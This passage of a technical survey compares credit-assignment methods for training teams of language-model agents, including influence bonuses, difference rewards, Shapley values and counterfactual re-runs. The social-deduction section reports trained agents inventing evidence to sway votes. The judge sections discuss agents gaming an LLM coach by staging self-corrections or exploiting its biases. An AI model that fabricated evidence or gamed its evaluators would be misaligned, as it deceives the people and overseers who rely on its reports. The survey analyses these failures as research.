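Learning to ignore unhelpful messages is a weaker safeguard for language models. Jaques and colleagues' agents started with symbols that meant nothing, so a symbol could gain influence only by being useful. A language model already responds to text before any team training, so a plausible but wrong plan can mislead it from the start. If the developer freezes the weights of the agent receiving the plan, as Moonshot did with the subagents in Kimi K2.5, that agent can't learn to ignore bad advice.

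Measuring influence closer to the final result doesn't solve this either. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) distinguishes influence on a response's wording, on the answer it contains and on the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, influence on the reward can't exceed one bit (0.69 nats), and it excludes any change that leaves the answer equally right or wrong. But it still doesn't separate help from harm, since the 0.37 nats above is a measure of influence on whether the answer is correct and is the same in both cases.

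*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of language models that exchange internal signals instead of text, makes a similar distinction by testing separately whether a receiver reacts to a message and whether the message's content improves the result. It found that similar overall effects can come from components that work against each other.

### A reasoner that stopped contributing

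*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether an influence bonus reduces laziness in language models. It starts from ReMA, an existing system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on a mathematics problem. The planner breaks the problem down and comments on progress, while the reasoner does the calculations. Both use the same weights with different prompts. ReMA trains them with a version of GRPO that gives every turn in a run the same advantage, based on whether the final answer is correct.

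In one example of this failure, the task was to count the ways of arranging the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated an answer of 2,520 itself. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 1,260, which the reasoner could have found by checking the letters.

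To measure laziness, Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked all attention to one message at a time. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes, so this hid the message from the model. They then measured, again by Kullback–Leibler divergence, how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. If the predictions barely change, the agent that wrote the hidden message contributed little to the next step.

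Before training, both roles had a substantial effect. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, changed much less. The team scored 75.0% untrained, 74.4% trained, and 75.6% trained with a prompt against trivial replies. A difference of 0.6 points is only three problems, so the scores are too close to show that laziness hurt the team or that the prompt helped. Across all seven benchmarks in the paper, ReMA's training raised the 7B team's average from 50.24% to 51.97%.

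A single agent trained with GRPO did better still, at 55.08%, which is better evidence of harm. Training with ReMA was also unstable. The 7B team's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps, and a 3B team collapsed after about 20.

### Does averaging over turns cause laziness?

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the problem to one detail of the training rule. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the run, so that long runs don't dominate. Take a two-turn run and a six-turn run that begin in the same way and then diverge. If everything else is equal, the turn at which they diverge gets these weights:

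| | Two-turn run | Six-turn run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (advantage +1) | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Wrong answer (advantage −1) | −0.50 | −0.17 |

Training therefore reinforces the short correct run three times as strongly as the long one. Runs with blank or copied replies tend to be shorter, as Zhang, Li and colleagues confirmed for the first 20 training steps. Training thus reinforces a blank reply that ends a successful run early more strongly than a useful reply in a longer successful run.

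When both answers are wrong, the rule favours the longer run. Their theorem shows that the shorter run normally produces the larger update, and when the advantage is negative, a larger update is a larger penalty. They mistakenly say that the rule favours short runs in this case because it penalises them less. They describe the same pattern in earlier work, where dividing by the number of tokens favoured short correct answers and needlessly long wrong ones.

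This weakens the explanation considerably. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra reward for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures cancel out on average. Dividing by the number of turns can then only magnify a difference that already exists, for instance if lazy runs succeeded more often early in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues compare the lengths of lazy and active runs but not their success rates, which would settle the question.

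Another, simpler explanation doesn't depend on the number of turns. When the planner solves the problem alone, a shared advantage reinforces the reasoner's blank reply as much as the planner's work.

### Adding influence to the advantage

Their revised system, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It stops dividing by the number of turns, adds an influence bonus, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The advantage of a single message becomes

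$$A_{\text{message}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,R$$

A_answer is the usual advantage from the final answer, C is the message's influence, and R is a reward for useful restarts. All three are on a standardised scale.

Calculating a message's influence during training has to take little compute. The software takes the next message the team actually wrote and compares how probable it is when the earlier message is visible and when it is hidden. It then averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning in other runs, so that one odd continuation or wording matters less. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", after a method of dividing credit that averages over many possible teams.

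The paper gives the comparison as

$$\Delta\ell = \log p_{\text{mask}} - \log p_{\text{full}}$$

where p_mask is the probability with the message hidden and p_full the probability with it visible. The sign looks wrong. Suppose the next message has a log-probability of −20 with the earlier message visible and −30 with it hidden. The earlier message made its successor far more likely, yet Δℓ is −10. Adding this with a positive weight would penalise the messages that did most to shape the next step. It is probably a misprint, since the influence of both agents rose in training with Dr. MAMR, but anyone reimplementing the method from the formula should reverse the subtraction.

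The same order of subtraction is correct in the restart reward. To compute this reward, the software hides the reasoner's earlier replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more likely. A restart earns +1 if hiding them makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite. Unlike the influence bonus, the restart reward therefore depends on whether the effect was good.

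| Average over seven mathematics benchmarks (%) | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.70 | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Team, ReMA | 42.62 | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Team, Dr. MAMR | 48.07 | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Dr. MAMR beat the single agent at every model size, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed its changes one at a time from the 7B team to find out which ones mattered.

| Solved (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
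|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

Removing the influence bonus lowered scores the most, by about 6.4 points on average across these four benchmarks, and left the team below the single agent's average of 46.2%. The AIME column is weak evidence, because 6.67 points is two problems out of 30, but the bonus also added 7 points on OlympiadBench, which has hundreds of problems. Continuing to divide by the number of turns lowered scores by about 5 points, so removing the division helped in practice even though the theory behind that change is incomplete.

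Some of the gain may have come from extra fine-tuning. The base model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. They don't describe a similar step for the single agent.

The bonus itself still rewards harmful influence, but its low weight limits the damage. In a group where half the runs succeed, the final answer contributes +1 or −1 to a message's advantage, and influence two standard deviations above average adds only 0.2. A message that influential still totals −0.8 if it led to a wrong answer. But when every run gets a problem wrong, the advantage from the answer is zero for all of them. Unless the software discards such groups, the influence bonus then determines which messages training reinforces, so training on the hardest problems could reward agents for confusing each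 other.

### Rewarding shifts towards the truth

Another solution is to make the influence reward depend on the outcome, so that a message gets a higher reward only if it moves others in the right direction. Hidden-role games suit this well because the software records the true roles, which are hidden from the players. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one imposter. The crewmates move between rooms doing tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

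Before the discussion and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to the real imposter. Adding these up gives the group's total belief, B, and the reward for a message is the change in that total:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

C_t is the set of living crewmates, q is a vote for the imposter, τ is everything that crewmate k has seen so far, and t′ is the previous time the software asked. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the total rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.3. In the planner example, with a starting probability of 0.5, the helpful message would earn +0.4 and the misleading one −0.4.

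Sarkar and colleagues combined this speaking reward with ordinary reinforcement learning on wins and tasks, and with a listening exercise that trained crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20% of games, as did a 7-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards alone did significantly better, and the full method won twice as often as that. After several rounds in which crewmates and imposters trained against each other, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

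Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training agents to listen. Adding the speaking reward made a relatively small difference, because crewmates that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training agents to use messages than for rewarding them for influence.

It also shows that rewarding agents for moving others towards the truth doesn't make them truthful. Trained crewmates often made up evidence to get the right player ejected. Simply naming a player made others more likely to vote against them, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, a form of herding. A crewmate can therefore get as much reward for inventing a sighting of the real imposter as for reporting a genuine one. Sarkar and colleagues call this behaviour potentially dangerous outside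 the game. They also trained the imposters with the same reward reversed, so that imposters were rewarded for making crewmates less sure of the truth.

### Persuasion without accurate beliefs

A mistaken speaker can mislead others unintentionally. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored how well an agent infers hidden roles ("social reading") separately from whether its messages change what others do ("social influence").

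The first experiments rewarded a single player only for whether its side won, with fixed language models as the other players. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to find hidden wolves, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon, where players approve or reject teams for missions, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

More specific rewards worked better. When the reward was the accuracy of the agent's guesses about hidden roles, a 7B Qwen model improved from about 55% to 78% in Avalon. In training for influence, also in Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the agent's message. The reward depended on whether the final vote had the result the agent was meant to bring about, and on how many votes had moved in that direction. Across five models, the share of votes that ended with the intended result rose by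 10.6 to 21.3 percentage points. Comparing the votes before and after the message directly tests its effect, which is possible here because a vote takes little time to repeat.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues then tested the two skills in Werewolf using only prompts, with no training. They instructed the villagers to keep track of who might be a wolf, to plan how to sway the others, or to do both.

| Games won by the villagers (%) | Neither | Reading | Influence | Both |
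|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14 | 18 | 16 | 19 |

Planning to influence others cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, but the same instruction combined with reading produced its best result. When agents argue more forcefully for a mistaken suspicion, the group is more likely to act on it. The other four models did slightly or moderately better with the influence instruction alone.

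For full games, the researchers trained every player on one side with a reward that combined both skills:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}} R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}} R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}} R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}} P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}} P_{\text{leak}}$$

The reading reward scores the agent's guesses against the true roles. For villagers, the influence reward measures whether other players follow the agent towards ejecting an actual wolf, not an innocent player. The auxiliary term rewards useful events such as ejecting a wolf. The two penalties are for badly formatted output and revealing secret information.

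The villagers' win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers also played 100 games against each of nine models playing the wolves, and won between 72% (against Kimi K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B). The reward didn't include winning, but villagers win by ejecting wolves, so the auxiliary term came close to rewarding wins. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues didn't train full teams without the influence term, so its share of the improvement is unknown. The earlier results for win-only rewards can't serve as a baseline either, because those runs trained one player instead of a whole side.

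### Paying for evidence

Rewarding agents for shifting beliefs towards the truth still encourages them to invent evidence, and it can punish honest reports. Suppose three agents each hold one rating for every flat on a shortlist. The best flat has ratings of 2, 9 and 9, while the others have only 6s. An agent that truthfully reports the 2 first makes the best flat look like the worst, so the others' belief in the right answer falls and the agent gets less reward than if it had kept quiet.

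*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) addresses both faults in a task of this kind. Agents earn a reward for sharing ratings that raise their teammates' probability of choosing the correct option. They earn nothing for naming the correct option without evidence, repeating a rating that everyone has heard, or passing on a false report. They are not penalized for a statement that their own information supports, even if it temporarily lowers their teammates' confidence in the correct option. They also earn a separate reward for using what others have shared, which fits Sarkar and colleagues' finding that listening mattered more than speaking.

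These rules require software with access to both the right answer and a list of which facts each agent holds. A puzzle built for training can easily supply both, but a team debugging unfamiliar code has no such list. A test suite can check the finished program, but not which of the team's messages were true.

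## How can a team's result be divided among its members?

Most credit assignment methods compare the team's result with a counterfactual, the result with one agent's contribution changed or removed. Credit assignment methods don't require information about which messages were true.

A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. A program contains one error, and two checkers, A and B, are each certain to catch it if they read the program. The team scores 1 if at least one checker reads it and 0 if neither does.

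### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward is the team's result minus the result with one agent's action replaced by a default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)\big)$$

Here, s is the situation, **u** is what all the agents did, **u**^{-a} is what every agent except a did, and c^a is the default action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility", because it resembles asking how the world would have turned out if the agent had never existed.

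The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, imagines the team assembling one member at a time. It averages what agent i adds on joining over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the full team of n agents, S is any group without agent i, and v(S) is the result that group would get. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

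Suppose both checkers check. Without A, B still catches the error, so A's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is B's. The Shapley value averages what each checker adds over the two orders in which they can join. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half.

To see what these numbers would teach A, we also need its reward in the other cases:

| A's reward | Team reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
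|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B checks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A checks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under either a team reward or a difference reward, A gains 1 by checking when B doesn't check, and nothing when B does. In general, an agent's action changes both rewards by the same amount, because the term subtracted in a difference reward doesn't depend on what the agent did. A difference reward removes variation caused by teammates, which makes learning faster, but it doesn't change the agent's incentives. If checking reduces A's reward, A learns to stop whenever B is reliable. That saves work, although both agents may stop at once and have to relearn.

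The Shapley value gives A 0.5 for checking even when B has already caught the error. Both therefore keep checking, which protects the team if one of them stops. But this split also rewards duplicated work. If each check takes 0.3 from the checker's reward, the team's total is 0.4 with two checks and 0.7 with one, yet the second checker still gains 0.2.

A second check is useful when the checkers are less reliable. If two checkers each independently catch the error 80% of the time, together they catch it 96% of the time. Each checker's expected difference reward is then 0.16, which is what the second checker adds, and each one's Shapley value is 0.48.

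Both methods are harder to apply to text. A difference reward needs a default action, and for a message this could be a blank reply, a generic one or no agent at all. The formula also holds the other agents' actions fixed, so deleting a plan changes nothing if the solver's answer stays as written. To measure the plan's effect, the software has to run the solver again without it. The Shapley value needs a result for every group of agents, or 8 groups for three agents and over a million for twenty. Some groups can't produce a result, such as a planner with no one to write the answer.

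### COMA, VDN and QMIX

Foerster and colleagues wanted to avoid both the extra simulations and the choice of a default. Their method, COMA (for "counterfactual multi-agent"), trains a central critic to predict the team's return, Q, from the situation and everyone's actions. It then compares an agent's action with the average over all the actions the agent might have taken:

$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

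τ^a is what agent a has seen and done so far. Suppose an agent in a battle can attack, wait or retreat, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic predicts team returns of 10, 6 and 2. The average is 7.2, so attacking has an advantage of +2.8, waiting −1.2 and retreating −5.2.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit has a short list of actions and the critic can value all of them in one pass. A language model has too many possible messages to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ messages of three tokens. Continuous actions can't be listed either, and for those Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from samples, which also works for text. AT-GRPO's four candidate replies to one prompt serve a similar purpose, as do the re-runs in C3. The computing demands and instability of central critics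 for language models are a separate obstacle.

Value decomposition takes another route and learns a separate value for each agent from the team reward alone. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assumed that these values add up to the team's:

$$Q(h^1, \ldots, h^d, a^1, \ldots, a^d) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$$

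Each agent's value depends only on its own history h and action a. Training adjusts these values until their sum predicts the team's return, and each agent then picks whichever of its own actions has the highest value. The method (VDN) was designed partly to address the lazy agent problem. The paper illustrates this problem with a football team rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse for the team, so that player learns not to shoot.

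The checkers' results don't add up in this way. If all four combinations occur equally often, the best additive fit gives each agent 0.625 for checking and 0.125 for skipping. This predicts 1.25 when both check, although the true result is 1. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, relaxed the assumption. Their mixing network can combine the agents' values in any way, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

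$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

QMIX can represent the checkers exactly, but it can't represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. For example, if two researchers must pick different sources without consulting each other, the better source for each depends on which one the other picks.

This limit is less serious for language model agents because they often take turns, so the second researcher could read the first one's choice. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, still object that a message's effect depends too much on context for QMIX's assumption to be safe. A more basic difficulty is that both methods choose the action with the highest value, and a model can't score every possible message the way it can score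 every possible next token.

### CCPO: comparing a pair with one agent alone

Li, Tian and colleagues' own method, CCPO, is a difference reward for a team of two. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each team run, the Solver also tries the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

The Thinker gets +1 if the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The Solver can't be scored by removing it, because there would be no answer, so its reward combines the team's result with its own solo result. The team's result gets more weight when the Thinker has tended to help.

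The comparison below is with a shared reward, using GRPO in both cases. The models trained on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

| Solved (%), shared reward → CCPO | MATH500 | MinervaMath | Gaokao 2023 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 13.6 → 14.7 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 20.0 → 35.0 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 16.5 → 20.2 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 25.0 → 35.0 | not given |
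| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 13.3 → 6.7 |

CCPO scored higher on MATH500 with all four models, but by only 5 to 11 problems, and each figure comes from a single training run. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, two of three teams scored lower on MATH500 under CCPO than under a shared reward, by 0.2 and 2.6 points. CCPO also uses more computation, because the Solver has to answer each problem twice as many times.

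The Thinker's credit is also noisy because it depends on the result of a lone Solver that never sees the Thinker's message. Suppose the team solves a problem in all four runs, while the four solo attempts go right, wrong, right, wrong. The Thinker's credits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so training reinforces its messages in the second and fourth runs only because unrelated attempts failed. This noise averages out over many runs, but a shared reward would not have added it.

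Subtracting the average of the solo attempts would remove the noise, but also the method's effect on the Thinker. GRPO already compares each run with the group's average, so subtracting the same number from every run changes nothing. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that their counterfactual leaves the expected update unchanged and can reduce noise, but they compare it with using no baseline, whereas GRPO already uses the group's average as one. The gains may instead come from the Solver's altered reward or from chance. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

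### SHARP: removing a worker from a finished run

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), makes a more informative comparison. A planner hands subtasks to workers that search the web or run Python code, and all of them use the same weights. After a run, the software hides one worker's report and has the planner answer again. Because the rest of the run is kept, the comparison can cancel out luck that had nothing to do with that worker.

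The name stands for "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy", and the paper gives the full Shapley formula. The credit it actually computes is a difference reward:

$$\text{credit}_{i,m} = R_{\text{acc}}(\tau_i) - R_{\text{acc}}(\tau_i^{\setminus m})$$

R_acc is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, τ_i is run i, and the second term is the result with worker m's report hidden. SHARP would therefore give each of our two checkers 0 instead of one half.

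A worker's total reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus up to 0.1 for valid tool calls. Without the tool term, a worker gets 1.8 if the team succeeded because of its report, 0.9 if the team would have succeeded anyway, and −0.9 if its report turned a right answer into a wrong one. A lazy worker on a successful team therefore still gets 0.9. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero, so creating a worker that contributes nothing lowers the planner's credit.

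With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56% over four sets of research questions, 1.75 points more than MATPO (30.81%), a similar planner-and-worker system trained with a shared reward. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.89%. The 14.05% improvement over multi-agent systems reported in the abstract is a relative gain over the average of four baselines, one of them untrained.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* also tests the two kinds of credit separately on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy was 47.00% with no individual credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% for the workers only and 50.76% for both. The test set has 200 questions, so the gain from crediting both is seven or eight questions. Computing the credit nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

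In the trained system, hiding a worker's report turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 13% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in about 4%. In the remaining 83%, it made no difference. Some of those workers may still have been useful, because a worker gets zero if another one found the same fact, as with the two checkers, or if the planner already knew the answer or failed for some other reason.

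Credit can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. One question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. With the report hidden, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this as an example of a harmful worker, so an accurate report received negative credit.

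### MAPPA: a coach scores every action

Another approach is to have a language model read the run and judge which agents did well. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) calls this judge a coach and the method MAPPA. After each action, the coach receives the agent's role, its input, what it wrote and any output from its tools, then scores the action from 0 to 10. A run with ten actions yields ten scores instead of one, and the agents can still learn from a failed run.

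The coach can also trace a failure to its source. In the data science experiments, a Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictive model on it, and an Analyst uses that model to make predictions. If the Analyst can't find a file that the Data Engineer should have saved, the coach's instructions are to blame the Data Engineer. (They don't fully protect the Analyst, since the scoring guide suggests only 2 or 3 points for code that crashes because of an earlier agent's failure.)

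The agents had separate weights, and the coach was a version of Gemini 2.5. A team of three Qwen3-4B models improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on AIME 2025, and a team of 1.5B models improved from 24.2% to 29.2%. In data science, successful attempts rose from 12 to 16 out of 24, or from 50.0% to 66.7%.

These figures compare each team with itself before training. With no team trained on a shared reward for comparison, they don't show how much the coach's credit added. They also come from single training runs, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, which inflates the gains.

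### Learning to impress the judge

A judge's scores can rise without the team improving. In one example from MAPPA, an agent working on a geometry problem dropped a wrong assumption, then got stuck and never reached the answer. The judge gave it 80% of the maximum score and praised its "excellent self-correction". An agent could earn similar praise by making mistakes on purpose and correcting them.

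Li, Ren and Yan did measure one possible bias. Some of their data science tasks were classification (predicting a category) and others were regression (predicting a number). The coach gave all three agents higher average scores on regression tasks, by 0.51 to 1.80 points. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training tasks.

| | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful classification attempts (%) | 43.8 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
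| Successful regression attempts (%) | 62.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Data Engineer's average score | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Data Engineer's extra score on regression | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |

They suggest that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression. The evidence for this is weak. The fall in classification is two attempts out of 16, and regression attempts succeeded more often from the start, so some of the extra score may have been deserved. The agents also couldn't choose which tasks they got. A simpler explanation is that MAPPA compares every action with one average across all agents and tasks, so actions in regression tasks tend to have positive advantages and actions in classification tasks negative ones, regardless of quality. This resembles the problem that Dr. MAS solved by giving each agent its own baseline.

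The Data Engineer's scores are a more direct warning sign. Between epochs 11 and 21, they rose by 10% while the team's success rate fell from 66.7% to 58.3%. But the other two agents' scores fell slightly, and with so few attempts this could be chance.

MAPPA's main defence is to tie some scores to measured results. If the final predictions are barely better than guessing, the Analyst can get at most 3 or 4 points, however good its work looks, but the other two agents have no such cap. The paper also recommends tracking behaviour such as response length and tool use, and proposes using several models as coaches or showing the coach its own scoring history.

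SEPO, the second method in Li, Tian and colleagues' paper, limits the judge's influence instead. The Thinker and Solver each score themselves and each other, and these scores determine each agent's share of the credit. A checker's verdict on the final answer contributes +1 or −1 to an agent's reward, and the agent's share can change that reward by at most 0.2. If an agent's share is 0.6 and its average share across the group of runs is 0.5, it gets 1.02 for a correct answer and −1.02 for a wrong one. An agent with a higher share therefore gets a larger penalty when the team fails. That makes sense if the scores measure how much an agent shaped the answer, but if they measure the quality of its work, the method punishes good work on a failed run.

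The limit is also less strict than it looks. If all four runs of a problem succeed and an agent's rewards are 1.02, 0.98, 1.02 and 0.98, dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The entire signal then comes from the models' evaluations of each other. In tests with three teams, SEPO scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than a shared reward on MATH500. On AMC 2023, it scored 10 points higher with one team, 2.5 higher with another and 7.5 lower with the third.

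Other researchers use a language model to assign credit to small neural networks, as in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), which Li, Tian and colleagues cite. Such work can show whether a language model judges teamwork well, but it isn't evidence about training teams of language models, because a small network that only chooses moves can't write a persuasive account of its own contribution, as a language model can.

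### Credit in words

When a judge gives only scores, most of its reasoning is lost. *LangMARL*, the prompt-rewriting system, keeps the critic's description of each agent's part in a run, and another model call turns it into a suggested change to that agent's instructions. The system then merges the suggestions from several runs, drops those that look like reactions to a single run, and rewrites the instructions once.

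The paper compares this with earlier methods that write one piece of feedback for the whole team and can therefore change a good agent's instructions because of a teammate's mistake. In *Pistonball*, a game in which a row of pistons moves up and down to roll a ball along, the critic can identify the piston that blocked the ball. With 20 pistons, LangMARL's average reward was 22.9, compared with 14.3 for the best alternative, TextGrad. LangMARL's lead was smaller on ordinary benchmarks, at 73.2% against 70.1% in coding and 60.2% against 59.1% in question answering. These tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are far weaker than current models.

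Replacing the individual credit with a shared reward clearly lowered performance in both *Pistonball* and the cooking game *Overcooked*, so individual feedback helped. This doesn't establish that the critic blamed the right agents. Moving the blamed piston and rerunning the simulation could have checked this in *Pistonball*, but the paper reports no such test.

*MAPRO* (2025) assigns blame without a central critic. Working backwards from the result, each agent writes down what the agents before it did wrong, and the system uses this feedback to make small changes to their prompts.

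Agents in LangMARL have less opportunity to impress the critic, because it gives advice for the next rewrite of their instructions rather than a score to maximise. A wrong diagnosis can still do harm, since it goes directly into an agent's instructions.

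## Can the value of one message be measured by re-running the team?

A developer can test what a message was worth by putting a different message in its place and letting the rest of the team finish the task again, instead of relying on a judge's or critic's estimate. If the team then fails more often, the original message was probably better.

Physical environments can rarely be returned to an earlier state. A football team can't put the ball and every player back where they were ten seconds ago to try another pass. Classical methods such as COMA therefore predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. When agents communicate only in text, however, the record of a run can contain everything they read. Software can cut that record off at any message, insert a different one and run the agents again from that point.

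### C3, step by step

*The Trace Is the State*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, turns this idea into a training method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation).

1. The team attempts a task, and the software records everything the agents read and write.
2. At one message, the agent writes n alternatives from exactly the same context.
3. The software resets the run to that point, inserts one of the alternatives and has the later agents finish. It does this c times for each alternative.
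4. The average reward over an alternative's continuations is its estimated value, Q̂.
5. The alternative's advantage is its own value minus the average value of the others.

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

Suppose a planner writes three plans and a solver attempts the task four times with each.

| Plan | Successes out of 4 | Value | Average of the other two | Advantage |
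|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

Training makes plan A more likely and plan C less likely. The solver failed once with plan A, perhaps through an arithmetic slip, but this lowered the plan's value by only a quarter.

Unlike AT-GRPO, C3 continues every candidate to the final reward, so it can credit a plan that pays off several turns later.

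### When is the credit correct on average?

C3's credit is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if three conditions hold. Restoring the record must restore everything that affects what happens next. The alternatives must be independent samples from the agent's current policy. The number of continuations must not depend on their results, which rules out adding continuations until a plan succeeds.

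Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Recorded:** the record includes every tool result, stored memory and decision about who acts next, and the reset restores them. The credit is unbiased.
- **Resampled:** part of the system is random, but the software can draw from the same distribution again. The credit is still unbiased, though noisier.
- **Hidden state:** something that affects the outcome is neither in the record nor drawn again, such as a database that an agent has changed. There is no guarantee that the credit is right.

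Besides adding noise, hidden state can make it impossible to tell from a text record alone even whether an action helped or hurt, as Zhang proves in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Suppose an agent picks one of two booking sites according to a setting that the log omits, and every booking succeeds. The log would look the same whether the first site works under both settings and the second under only one, or the other way round, so it can't show which site is better.

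### Removing an agent measures something else

C3 replaces a message with another that the agent could have written, whereas CCPO removes the message. Under CCPO, later agents read a prompt with a gap where the plan should be, which never happens in a normal run.

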